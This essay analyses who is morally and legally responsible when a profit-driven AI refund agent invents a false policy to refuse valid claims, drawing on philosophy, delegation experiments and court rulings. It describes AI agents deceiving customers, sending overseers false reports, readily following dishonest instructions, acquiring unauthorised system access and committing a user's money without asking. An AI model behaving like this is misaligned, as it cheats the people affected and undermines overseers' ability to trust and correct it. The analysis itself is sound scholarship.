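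What a manager ought to foresee also changes as evidence builds up. A manager who put an agent in charge of refunds in 2023 could fairly say that nobody had yet seen one cheat customers. A manager at a large retailer could hardly say so by late 2026, after a year of tests in which agents with profit goals cheated customers. The owner of a flower shop who bought a finished product might still have an excuse, particularly if the agent builder didn't disclose its own tests. A manager might also have an excuse if she chose a model with a clean record and tried it on the shop's own claims, but the supplier later replaced the model without telling her.

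Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeing a class of failures can establish a duty of care, but doubts whether it can divide the fault, since the developer, the agent builder and the retailer could all foresee the same failures. Yao instead looks at what the human and the agent each decided. In many tasks, the human decides "what" to do and the agent works out "how" to do it.

One of Yao's cases concerns Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao's crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or a means the agent chose without proposing it to him.

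The retailer's managers can likewise say that nobody asked them about a false policy. But Heyneman's agent made a choice that lost him money (he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend), while the retailer's agent made one that gained the retailer $760,000 of its customers' money. Someone at the retailer is likely to find out eventually where the money came from. A manager who then keeps it, or leaves the agent running for another quarter, has chosen the harm.

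### Replies to the argument

Several philosophers reject Matthias's conclusion on grounds other than foresight. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. After a harm, people look for a guilty party, but they also demand explanations, object and insist on changes. At the retailer, this could mean correcting the agent, giving it a new goal and calling the managers to account. These steps would stop the refusals even if nobody was to blame, though a customer would still not know whether anybody had wronged her.

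In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and claims that too many people are responsible rather than too few. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against accidents. He may only need to explain what happened and say that he did his best.

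By this test, the retailer's managers, the agent builder and probably the developer all owe the customers an answer, since each contributed to the refusals and had some duty to prevent them. This would fill the gap in moral accountability but not the gap in culpability, because people can answer for a harm and still show that they were not at fault. Kiener says explicitly that he means a duty to answer for the harm, not blame for it.

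Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that a self-driving car acts in collaboration with the people who set its aims, supervise it and can stop it, rather than alone. He therefore holds the people in charge mainly responsible, much as a boss is responsible for work she assigns. The invented case fits this description well, because the agent worked towards a goal its managers chose, and they could read its messages to customers and switch it off. Nyholm's argument is less convincing where the people in charge cannot see what the machine is doing, for instance because it sends them false reports.

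Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares AI systems to companies. A company has goals, forms judgements through its procedures and acts on them, so List holds that it can bear responsibility itself, in addition to any that its staff bear. Suppose the retailer's finance department knew that spending on refunds had fallen by 19%, and its call centre knew that customers were quoting a policy nobody recognised. The company had both facts even though no single employee did, and it could have had a procedure for putting them together. It makes sense to blame the retailer for not having such a procedure, even if each employee behaved reasonably.

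Blaming a company conflicts with Sparrow's view that punishment must cause suffering, because a company feels nothing, so anyone who accepts corporate blame needs another reason not to blame the refund agent. One possible reason is that a company can respond to blame. Its board can admit the wrong, repay customers from company funds and change its procedures, whereas the agent has no funds and the retailer can replace it overnight. List thinks that AI systems might one day qualify as responsible too. In practice, blaming only the company may not satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the public was not content with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

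Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that the people who design a computer system should take responsibility for what it does, even if they are not to blame. Their work connects them to the result, much as a parent is connected to a window her child broke and pays for it. A retailer following this advice would apologise, repay the $760,000 and fix the agent without waiting for anyone to prove fault. This is probably the best thing it could do, but it is voluntary, and a business that has profited from a harm has a reason to refuse.

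Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If every option wrongs somebody, as when a hospital has too few ventilators, it may be a relief that no person has to carry the guilt of choosing. But valid refund claims do not force a tragic choice, because the retailer owes the money and can afford to pay it.

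### The problem of many hands

Blame can also disappear because many people each did a little. Scholars of government called this the problem of many hands decades before AI agents existed. The 20,000 refusals could happen only because engineers trained a model that was prone to making things up, a designer at the agent builder left out a check on cited policies, one manager set the goal, another approved the payment tool, and the supervisor missed the pattern. If 50 people had a part in it, an equal share of the $760,000 would be $15,200 each, and each person's share of the blame would seem too small to mention.

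Kiener rejects this arithmetic. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that each person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people join in. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, both are fully responsible for his death, and neither can use the other as an excuse.

It is less clear whether anyone is to blame when each contribution was necessary for the harm but not enough by itself. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up whenever it detects clear conditions, including brief gaps in fog. Its owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, but neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. The invented refusals are a similar case if both the retailer's profit goal and the model's tendencies were needed to produce them.

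Whether such contributors are less responsible than the assassins depends on what it means to cause something. If it means supplying the force that brings a result about, they are less responsible, because each supplied less than was needed. If it means making a difference to whether the result happens, they are not, because there would have been no crash if either had not contributed. Kiener holds that degrees of responsibility may vary, but that everyone who contributed still has to answer for the result.

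Danaher worries that blame spread across a large team becomes too weak to match the harm. He is right that blame weakens, but this happens because people in large teams know little about one another's work, not because of the team's size. For example, an engineer who trained the model may never have heard of the retailer.

It is therefore more useful to ask what each person knew, what she could have done, and how hard it would have been than to calculate her share of the blame. The manager who set the goal stands out by this measure. She knew what the agent was for, she could see the refund figures, and she could have had someone read a hundred refusals in an afternoon.

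Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a simpler rule for long chains: whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. Burgess admits that a search for one culprit will often fail. The rule goes too far in giving the end user final responsibility for using the service at all. That may be fair to someone who picks an agent to run errands, but a customer with a cracked kettle did not pick the retailer's refund agent, so responsibility for that agent should stop at the retailer.

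### What people ask machines to do

Matthias describes people who cannot know what their machines will do, but some people may prefer not to know. Köbis and colleagues found that AI models follow dishonest instructions more readily than humans do, and they also studied the people who gave the instructions.

Their first study had 597 participants and used a standard test of cheating. In each of ten rounds, a participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports it and earns one cent for each point reported. Someone who reports ten sixes makes 60 cents, while an honest player makes 35 cents on average. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report for them, and each gave it instructions in a different way.

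| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the machine on one of three sets of reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

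In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whatever the method, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The researchers attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who has to tell a machine to report a six after rolling a one can't avoid noticing the lie. If she sets a goal with a dial instead, the machine works out the lie for her. Because the first study assigned people to groups at random, the fall in honest instructions from 75% to 15% suggests that about 60 in every 100 people would be honest if they had to write rules, but not if they only had to set a goal.

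The stakes were a few cents, and the cheating did not visibly hurt anyone. Honesty also does not mean exactly the same thing in each group, because setting a dial is vaguer than writing a false rule. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported die rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

Machines in general did not have this effect on people. In a later study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with rules, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. In a version based on paying tax, people did ask machines to cheat more, but only slightly. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for humans. The open-ended goal therefore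 seems to be the greater danger. A manager can give an agent a list of conditions for paying a claim, which resembles the rules, or an order to raise quarterly profit, which resembles the dial.

The humans followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. A manager who gives staff a questionable target can expect some of them to object, which warns her that something is wrong, but she may not get that warning from an AI agent.

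Managers may also get dishonesty without asking for it when they choose which agent to use. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past die-roll reports of several agents and let them pick one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A retailer that compares refund agents only by how much money they save could pick a dishonest one without noticing.

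### The manager who names only the target

A profit goal is not wrong in itself, and sales staff work towards targets every day. The experiments cannot show what a particular manager was thinking, but they weaken the defence that she never told the agent to cheat. Most of the people who set the dial never told the machine to lie either, but they asked for the money that lying would bring.

In the die-roll task, the only way to raise profit is to lie. A business can also raise profit honestly, by buying more cheaply or wasting less stock, so a manager who asks for profit has not necessarily asked for dishonesty. How much this reduces her blame depends on how narrow the agent's job is. An agent that runs a whole shop has many honest ways to earn more. One that only handles refunds has few, such as catching fraudulent claims or working more cheaply, so telling it to raise profit comes closer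 to telling it to refuse people who should be paid.

How much blame the manager deserves then depends on her state of mind. If she wanted valid claims refused and chose a vague goal to avoid saying so, she is as much to blame as if she had written the false policy herself. If she suspected what was happening and avoided looking, she was reckless. If the danger never occurred to her, she was careless, and how careless depends on how much she should have known about agents like hers. If she listed the conditions for paying a claim, tested the agent and read a sample of its refusals, she may deserve no blame, though she would probably have noticed the problem before the agent refused 20,000 valid claims.

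The gap that remains is smaller than the one Matthias described. Nineteen thousand customers have lost money to something that looks like fraud, but the worst anyone at the retailer did may have been failing to check. Danaher thinks people deserve punishment for intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but not for ordinary negligence. On his view, the customers could be right to feel cheated even if nobody deserves to be punished for cheating them.

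### Are people less angry at a machine?

Public anger can put pressure on a business even when nobody deserves punishment, but people may feel less anger when software does the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. This seems to be because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice.

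This complicates Danaher's prediction that people harmed by machines will search for someone to punish. If they are less angry, fewer will search, and the company benefits. The effect may be weaker for refunds than for hiring, because a customer who doubts that software can be prejudiced can still easily believe that the company is greedy, and here the company did keep her money.

An agent's design can also affect whom or what people blame. Danaher describes research in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. In another study, people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. Danaher warns that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies to draw blame away from themselves. A retailer could do so by giving its refund agent a human name and a chatty manner, and leaving its refusals unexplained.

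Weaker outrage could also mean that fewer customers fight a refusal. A customer who thinks an employee lied to her has more reason to complain than one who blames a computer glitch.

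## What does the business using the agent owe its customers?

The business owes its customers what it would owe them if an employee had dealt with their claims. A retailer whose agent refuses a valid refund still has to pay it. The retailer may also break consumer law if the agent gives a false reason for the refusal, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead the customer. A Canadian tribunal and several German courts have rejected the defence that a business is not responsible for what its software tells the public. However, those cases involved software that got facts wrong, not agents that cheated customers to raise profit.

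### A refusal does not cancel the debt

If a kettle arrives cracked, the retailer usually owes the customer a repair, a replacement or a refund, depending on the country and the terms of sale. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives her 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund, and the retailer's policy cannot remove that right.

Liability for breaking a contract is usually strict, so the retailer is liable however carefully it chose its agent. The customer only needs to show that the retailer owed her $40 and has not paid, not who or what wrote the refusal, or why. Giving up after one email does not normally end her claim. She generally has six years to sue in England and four in most US states. The 19,000 customers who gave up could therefore still claim their $760,000, although hardly anyone sues over $40.

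Contract law may help a customer less if the agent promised her more than the retailer wanted to give, or gave her false information that led her to buy something. In either case, she has to show that the agent's words count as the retailer's.

### How an agent's act becomes the business's act

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. It is likely to be one of the most important legal frameworks for AI agents, according to *Agentic AI Part II*, a blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Judges developed the rules for human representatives, such as sales staff, and some of the rules suit software better than others.

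Under the definition in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a representative has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the business has communicated to her, that it wants her to act as she does. It is doubtful whether software believes anything, so a court would probably have to ask how a sensible clerk would have understood the same instructions. A clerk whose manager told her to raise quarterly profit might start enforcing the deadline for returns, but she could not reasonably think the manager wanted her to make up a policy. Actual authority would therefore cover the agent's ordinary decisions but probably not the false refusals.

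A representative has apparent authority if the customer reasonably believes that it can act for the business, and if something the business did gave her that belief. A retailer that sends customers to an agent on its refund page gives them good reason to think that the agent can settle their claims. If the agent promises someone $150 when its secret limit is $100, the retailer probably has to pay the $150. But a customer who talks the agent into selling her a $900 television for $1 would struggle to show that she reasonably believed the retailer had agreed.

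A business can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Keeping the benefit can be enough if the business knows the main facts, or knows that it doesn't have them and goes ahead anyway. The retailer does not ratify the act by keeping the $760,000 before anyone notices where the money came from, but it probably does if its finance director reads the complaints, works out what happened and still keeps the money.

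Strictly speaking, all these rules apply only when a person, not a computer program, acted for the business. A court could apply them by analogy, or it could skip them and treat whatever the agent does as the retailer's own act, just as a shop is responsible when its till overcharges people.

Holding a business responsible for its software is simplest when the software is predictable. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, described in The Business Times, a glitch led a trading program to make cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had intended, which it could do because the program always followed its instructions exactly. But if an AI agent does something its programmers never considered, a court that treats the agent as a tool has to explain why the business should answer for a choice that nobody there made.

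### Vicarious liability needs a human wrongdoer

Under vicarious liability, a court first finds that an employee committed a tort, for example by deceiving a customer, and only then makes the employer pay for it. Software cannot commit a tort, so a court cannot make that finding about an AI agent.

If a clerk had invented the policy to please her boss, customers could sue the retailer for her deceit. Oddly, they cannot use this route when an agent doing the same work invents the same policy, although the retailer gains just as much. A court could treat the agent as if it were an employee, but it would then have to decide what counts as carelessness or dishonesty in software.

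Customers can still base a claim on a human employee's carelessness. The manager who gave the agent control of refunds without testing it may have been negligent, in which case the retailer would be vicariously liable for her. Customers can also argue that the retailer itself failed to take reasonable care, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a business's liability for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot's answer wrongly gave travellers 90 days to claim the discount, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

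Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto, bought a ticket back a few days later, and applied for the discount within a week of the first booking. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. It said it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt had not accepted.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

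That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt also needed a legal ground for compensation. Rivers chose negligent misrepresentation, a tort that requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He found that all five were present. The link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

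He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, which makes C$812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost. (Rivers seems to have made two mistakes in adding up the fares. By the prices in his decision, Moffatt paid C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and two bereavement tickets would have cost C$969.48, not C$979.48. The damages should therefore have been C$20 higher.)

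The decision carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. In an email to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that the airline had been careless without examining how it had built or tested the chatbot. Air Canada gave him no evidence about either, and it did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company with a good lawyer and a year of test records might do better.

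The refund cases also differ from Moffatt's. Moffatt bought tickets because of what the chatbot said. The customer with the cracked kettle had already bought it, and she relied on the agent's false policy only by giving up on a refund. But she may not need this tort, because she can sue for the refund itself.

### Two German rulings

A German case is closer to that of the invented retailer. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a beauty clinic whose two managing directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the clinic's chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. It also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. The chatbot ended each of its three answers by asking whether the user would like an appointment.

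The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no person had decided what it answered. An outside company had built it and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which were correct. The clinic also thought that people knew not to trust a chatbot.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all these arguments. It held that the chatbot was a technical tool the clinic used to communicate with patients, so its answers were the clinic's own conduct. Germany's highest civil court had already taken this view of software that assembled contracts automatically. The clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit its answers. After the association complained, the clinic had an instruction and a word filter added, and the false answers stopped. The clinic was also responsible for the actions of the company that built the chatbot.

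The court added that the clinic would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, the chatbot could obviously make up an answer, and the clinic could easily have prevented this, so it should have done so before launch. By the same reasoning, a retailer should find out how its agent handles claims for faulty goods before any customer makes one.

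The Hamm ruling depends heavily on control, and a business has less control over an agent's strategy than over one wrong answer. The clinic only had to block the German word for "specialist", but a filter like that would not stop an agent that finds new reasons to refuse. The retailer can still change the agent's goal or turn it off, though, and a court that follows the ruling would probably consider that enough control.

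The court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. No patient had asked for compensation. The court also allowed a further appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not yet final in June.

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher's supposed tricks for trapping people in subscriptions. The summary mixed up the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

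Google relied on the rule that a search engine has to act only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The court held that this rule does not cover AI summaries, because people can manage without them, whereas nobody could use the internet without search engines. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The fact that users could have checked the links did not excuse Google. The court issued an interim injunction, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

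Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, connects these rulings with similar ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg, and concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for what the system says. That is a reasonable forecast, but it goes further than the rulings. The Munich order is provisional, the claimants there were businesses protecting their reputations, and neither the Munich court nor the Hamm court had to decide who pays when an agent keeps a customer's money.

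### Consumer law rarely depends on intent

The clinic lost under a law against misleading consumers, and the association did not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Under consumer law, liability often depends on what a business told people and how that was likely to affect them. This makes the law well suited to a harm that no person chose.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits false statements that are likely to change an average consumer's decisions, including whether to use her rights under a contract. A made-up policy that persuades people to drop valid claims is such a statement. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may also have to compensate its customers. For example, if refund requests amount to 8% of the invented retailer's sales, it sells $200 million of goods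 a year, and the maximum fine would be $20 million.

Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, businesses should test an agent before deployment, instruct it to respect customers' legal rights, and monitor it afterwards. A business that buys an agent should check that the supplier has trained it to comply with consumer law. In the guidance's refund example, reviewers should check that decisions reflect what each customer asked for and any differences in time limits or amounts due. The retailer's supervisor would have noticed the false policy if she had compared even a few refusals with the rulebook.

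The guidance shows how the regulator reads the law, and a court could disagree. It also leaves open how far good precautions protect a business whose agent cheats customers anyway. The CMA says the business is ultimately responsible for anything illegal the agent does, but it also warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't train its agent or is slow to fix problems, which might suggest that a careful business is safe. Care will probably matter more when the CMA decides whether to open a case and how large a fine to impose than when it decides whether the business broke the law.

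### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law that prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that could affect her choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the business intended to mislead anyone. A false reason for refusing a refund meets this test because it can lead the customer to stop asking for her money.

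A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has long accepted that small losses to many people can add up to substantial harm. The refusal gave customers a false reason to think they would lose if they contested it, so the retailer would have a weak argument that they could have avoided the harm by doing so, as 5% did.

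The law is less useful for getting money back. Customers cannot sue under it, though they can often sue under state consumer laws. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the FTC to get refunds for them in court.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he said he would resist the "anthropomorphising of these tools" for as long as he was chairman. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems carrying out their instructions.

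He was talking mainly about developers, after incidents in which agents had gained unauthorised access to computer systems. The principle would also apply to a retailer, but his argument only partly fits the refund case, because the retailer told its agent to raise profit, not to lie. Holding the retailer responsible for the lies also requires the Hamm court's point that the business chose the tool and could control it, whether or not it gave the particular order.

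As of early October 2026, no federal case seems to have targeted an agent's treatment of customers. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reviews the agency's recent AI cases, which concern false claims about what AI products can do. For example, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 over an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's phones. The service actually consisted of email lists resold at a large markup.

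The FTC's suit against JustAnswer comes a little closer, because a chatbot draws customers in. KIOS's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026) describes how the chatbot asks about a person's problem, then presents a form to join for $1 or $5. The company allegedly also charges a monthly fee of up to $79 that it mentions only in fine print. JustAnswer says it publishes its prices clearly. The complaint is about the fee and the form, which people designed, rather than the chatbot's own behavior.

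Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for safety. The investigation concerns what agents did, but it is reportedly about security and the handling of consumer data, and it may never lead to a case.

The FTC has also become more cautious about acting against AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because the possibility of misuse alone did not make the tool illegal. That reasoning helps companies that sell tools, but not a retailer whose own messages to customers are false.

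A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 may be more relevant. DiResta explains that under this proposal, an AI system's wrong answer may be deceptive if it results from a design choice to put another aim ahead of what users reasonably expect, but not every wrong answer is deceptive. This is close to the difference between an error and a strategy. Customers expect a refund desk to apply the returns policy, while the retailer's agent has the goal of raising profit. However, the proposal deals with AI companies, and the FTC is mainly worried about hidden ideological aims.

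Under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving people by clearly disclosing the agent's other aim. Disclosure would not be enough for a refund agent. A notice that the agent is trying to save the retailer money might correct the customer's expectations, but the retailer would still owe her $40.

### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, codified at Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants from blaming a harm on an AI system's autonomy, so a defendant there could not use Air Canada's argument.

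The section does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. It also leaves the defendant its other defences. In a negligence case, the retailer could argue that its agent did not cause the customer's loss, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the false policy, or that the model's developer was partly at fault.

A business cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable retailer could have predicted what the agent would do. The same evidence could support both arguments, so the unforeseeability defence could bring back some of what the legislature removed. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The unforeseeability defence has become weaker as evidence about agents with profit goals has accumulated.

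Blaming the developer may not reduce what the customer receives. Under California's general rules, a defendant who is partly at fault can owe a victim all of her financial loss and then seek a share from the others at fault.

### When a manager adopts the agent's policy

In the original example, the agent refuses the 20,000 claims by itself. Now suppose it can only make recommendations. It proposes that the retailer treat cracks as normal wear and stop paying for them, which it estimates will save $800,000 a quarter. A manager approves the policy, and staff send the same 20,000 refusals.

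| Claim against the retailer | Agent refuses by itself | Manager adopts the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The retailer owes the unpaid refunds | The retailer owes the unpaid refunds |
| Misleading customers | The retailer cites a policy that does not exist | The policy exists, but the retailer misstates what customers are entitled to |
| Negligence | Depends on how the retailer set up and checked the agent | Depends on how the manager checked the proposal |
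| Vicarious liability | Only for an employee's wrong, such as careless supervision | For the manager's wrong, if she committed one |

The manager's approval makes the policy real, but doesn't make it lawful to apply to these customers. A retailer can often choose how generous to be with people who simply change their minds, and it may tighten those terms for future sales, but it cannot change them for people who have already bought their kettles. In the UK, it also cannot use a policy to take away customers' rights over faulty goods.

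The manager has authority to set refund policy, so her decision binds the retailer just as it would if the idea had come from a consultant. There is no longer a question of how the agent's act became the retailer's. The retailer could also be vicariously liable, because the manager can commit a wrong that the agent could not.

How she came to approve the policy affects her legal position more than the customers'. If she believed the agent when it told her that the rule was already in the terms of sale, she may have been careless not to check. If she knew that the claims were valid and wanted the savings, the refusals start to look like fraud. In the original case, it is much less clear whether anyone at the retailer had the intent or knowledge that fraud requires. A dishonest business could therefore have a reason to let the agent decide, even though it would owe customers the same refunds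 either way.

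## When are the makers of the model or agent liable?

The companies that make an agent can be liable for what it does, but a customer who has lost only money will usually find it hard to sue them. She has no contract with them, and courts rarely make a careless company pay strangers for purely financial losses. The agent builder is more likely to be liable than the developer of the underlying model, because it knew what job the agent would do.

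The customer with the cracked kettle does not need a claim against the makers as long as the retailer can pay the $40 it owes her anyway. She would need one if the retailer went bankrupt. Someone who never had a contract with the retailer, such as the owner of a website that its agent broke into, might also need one.

### Do the makers owe customers a duty of care?

Without a contract, the customer's main option is to sue for negligence. She must first show that the developer or the agent builder owed her a duty of care. This is the weakest part of her claim because her loss is pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not follow from injury or damage to property.

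Courts restrict claims for purely financial losses because one careless act can cost many people money. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a steel factory. The contractor had to pay for the metal that spoiled in the furnace, but not for the profit the factory lost on later batches while the power was off. In 2019 California's Supreme Court likewise refused compensation to businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove residents from their homes.

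A company can still owe a duty if it takes on responsibility towards a particular person, for example by answering her questions, as Air Canada did through its chatbot. But a refund agent writes in the retailer's name, and the customer may not know who made the agent. According to the law firm Bristows, a draft of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement applies essentially the same analysis to physical and economic loss. Even on that view, a court would have to find a duty before considering the rest of the claim.

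IMDA's group of Singapore lawyers ran into a related problem, because Singapore's courts consider how close and direct the relationship between the two sides was. An agent builder that owed a duty of care to everyone its agent might affect would owe one to the whole world. In reply, the group noted that the makers intend their products for large-scale use and often have to keep repairing them after the sale. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce similarly suggested that supplying software updates could support a duty of care. But an agent builder sends its updates to the retailer, so they are better evidence of a duty to the retailer than to its customers.

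### What would reasonable care have required?

If a court finds a duty, the customer must show that the maker fell short of it. The IMDA group listed precautions that each company could take. A developer could train its model to follow instructions, build in safeguards against illegal conduct, and tell agent builders about any bad behavior that remains. An agent builder could test the finished agent, require a person to approve some actions, and disclose the risks it could not remove.

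Nobody has settled how much care a developer must take to avoid liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* cites Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still forming. An essay in Noema argues that a developer that carried out the standard tests would probably not be liable if someone evaded its safeguards to run a scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. But that example involves a human wrongdoer, and a developer may find it harder to avoid liability when the model itself comes up with the scam.

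American judges sometimes apply a test that goes back to *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it could have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose the agent builder could have spent $20,000 on a check that any policy the agent cites appears in the retailer's rulebook, and that it should have foreseen a 10% chance of the $760,000 loss. The expected loss was $76,000, so the builder should have added the check.

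The same calculation is harder for the developer. Retraining a model might cost millions, but the model may serve thousands of retailers, so the expected losses are larger too. The developer could also argue, with some justification, that a check in the finished agent would prevent this particular harm more cheaply.

### Which company caused the refusals?

The customer must also prove that the maker's carelessness caused her loss. Some members of the IMDA group thought it might be nearly impossible to pinpoint what went wrong inside an agent, while others thought courts already deal with evidence this difficult. An expert can read the agent's ordinary code if the company hands it over. But a claim about the model may depend on whether its training data was adequate, and no rule sets how much data is enough.

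English law has one way to relax the requirement. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the principle of material contribution, which can apply when several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then only has to show that a party probably contributed materially to the harm. Courts have used it in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence, and the UK taskforce saw no reason in principle why they could not use it for AI.

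The customer might not need to rely on material contribution. If the false policy required both the retailer's profit goal and the model's tendencies, each passes the usual test of causation. Material contribution would be more useful if, for example, the developer, the agent builder and the retailer had all skipped a test, but nobody could show that any one of those tests would have exposed the problem.

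Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. By the same logic, 20,000 refusals under a policy that does not exist show that someone did something badly wrong, but a court would need a default rule to determine who from the refusals alone. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the models should share it when their own choices contribute to the harm.

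### English law on what an agent does by itself

The last element is foreseeability, on which the UK taskforce gave its clearest answer. Its main conclusion on agents, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is that it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce's statement, by Lavy and colleagues, does not bind the courts, but judges will probably consult it because they have heard few AI cases.

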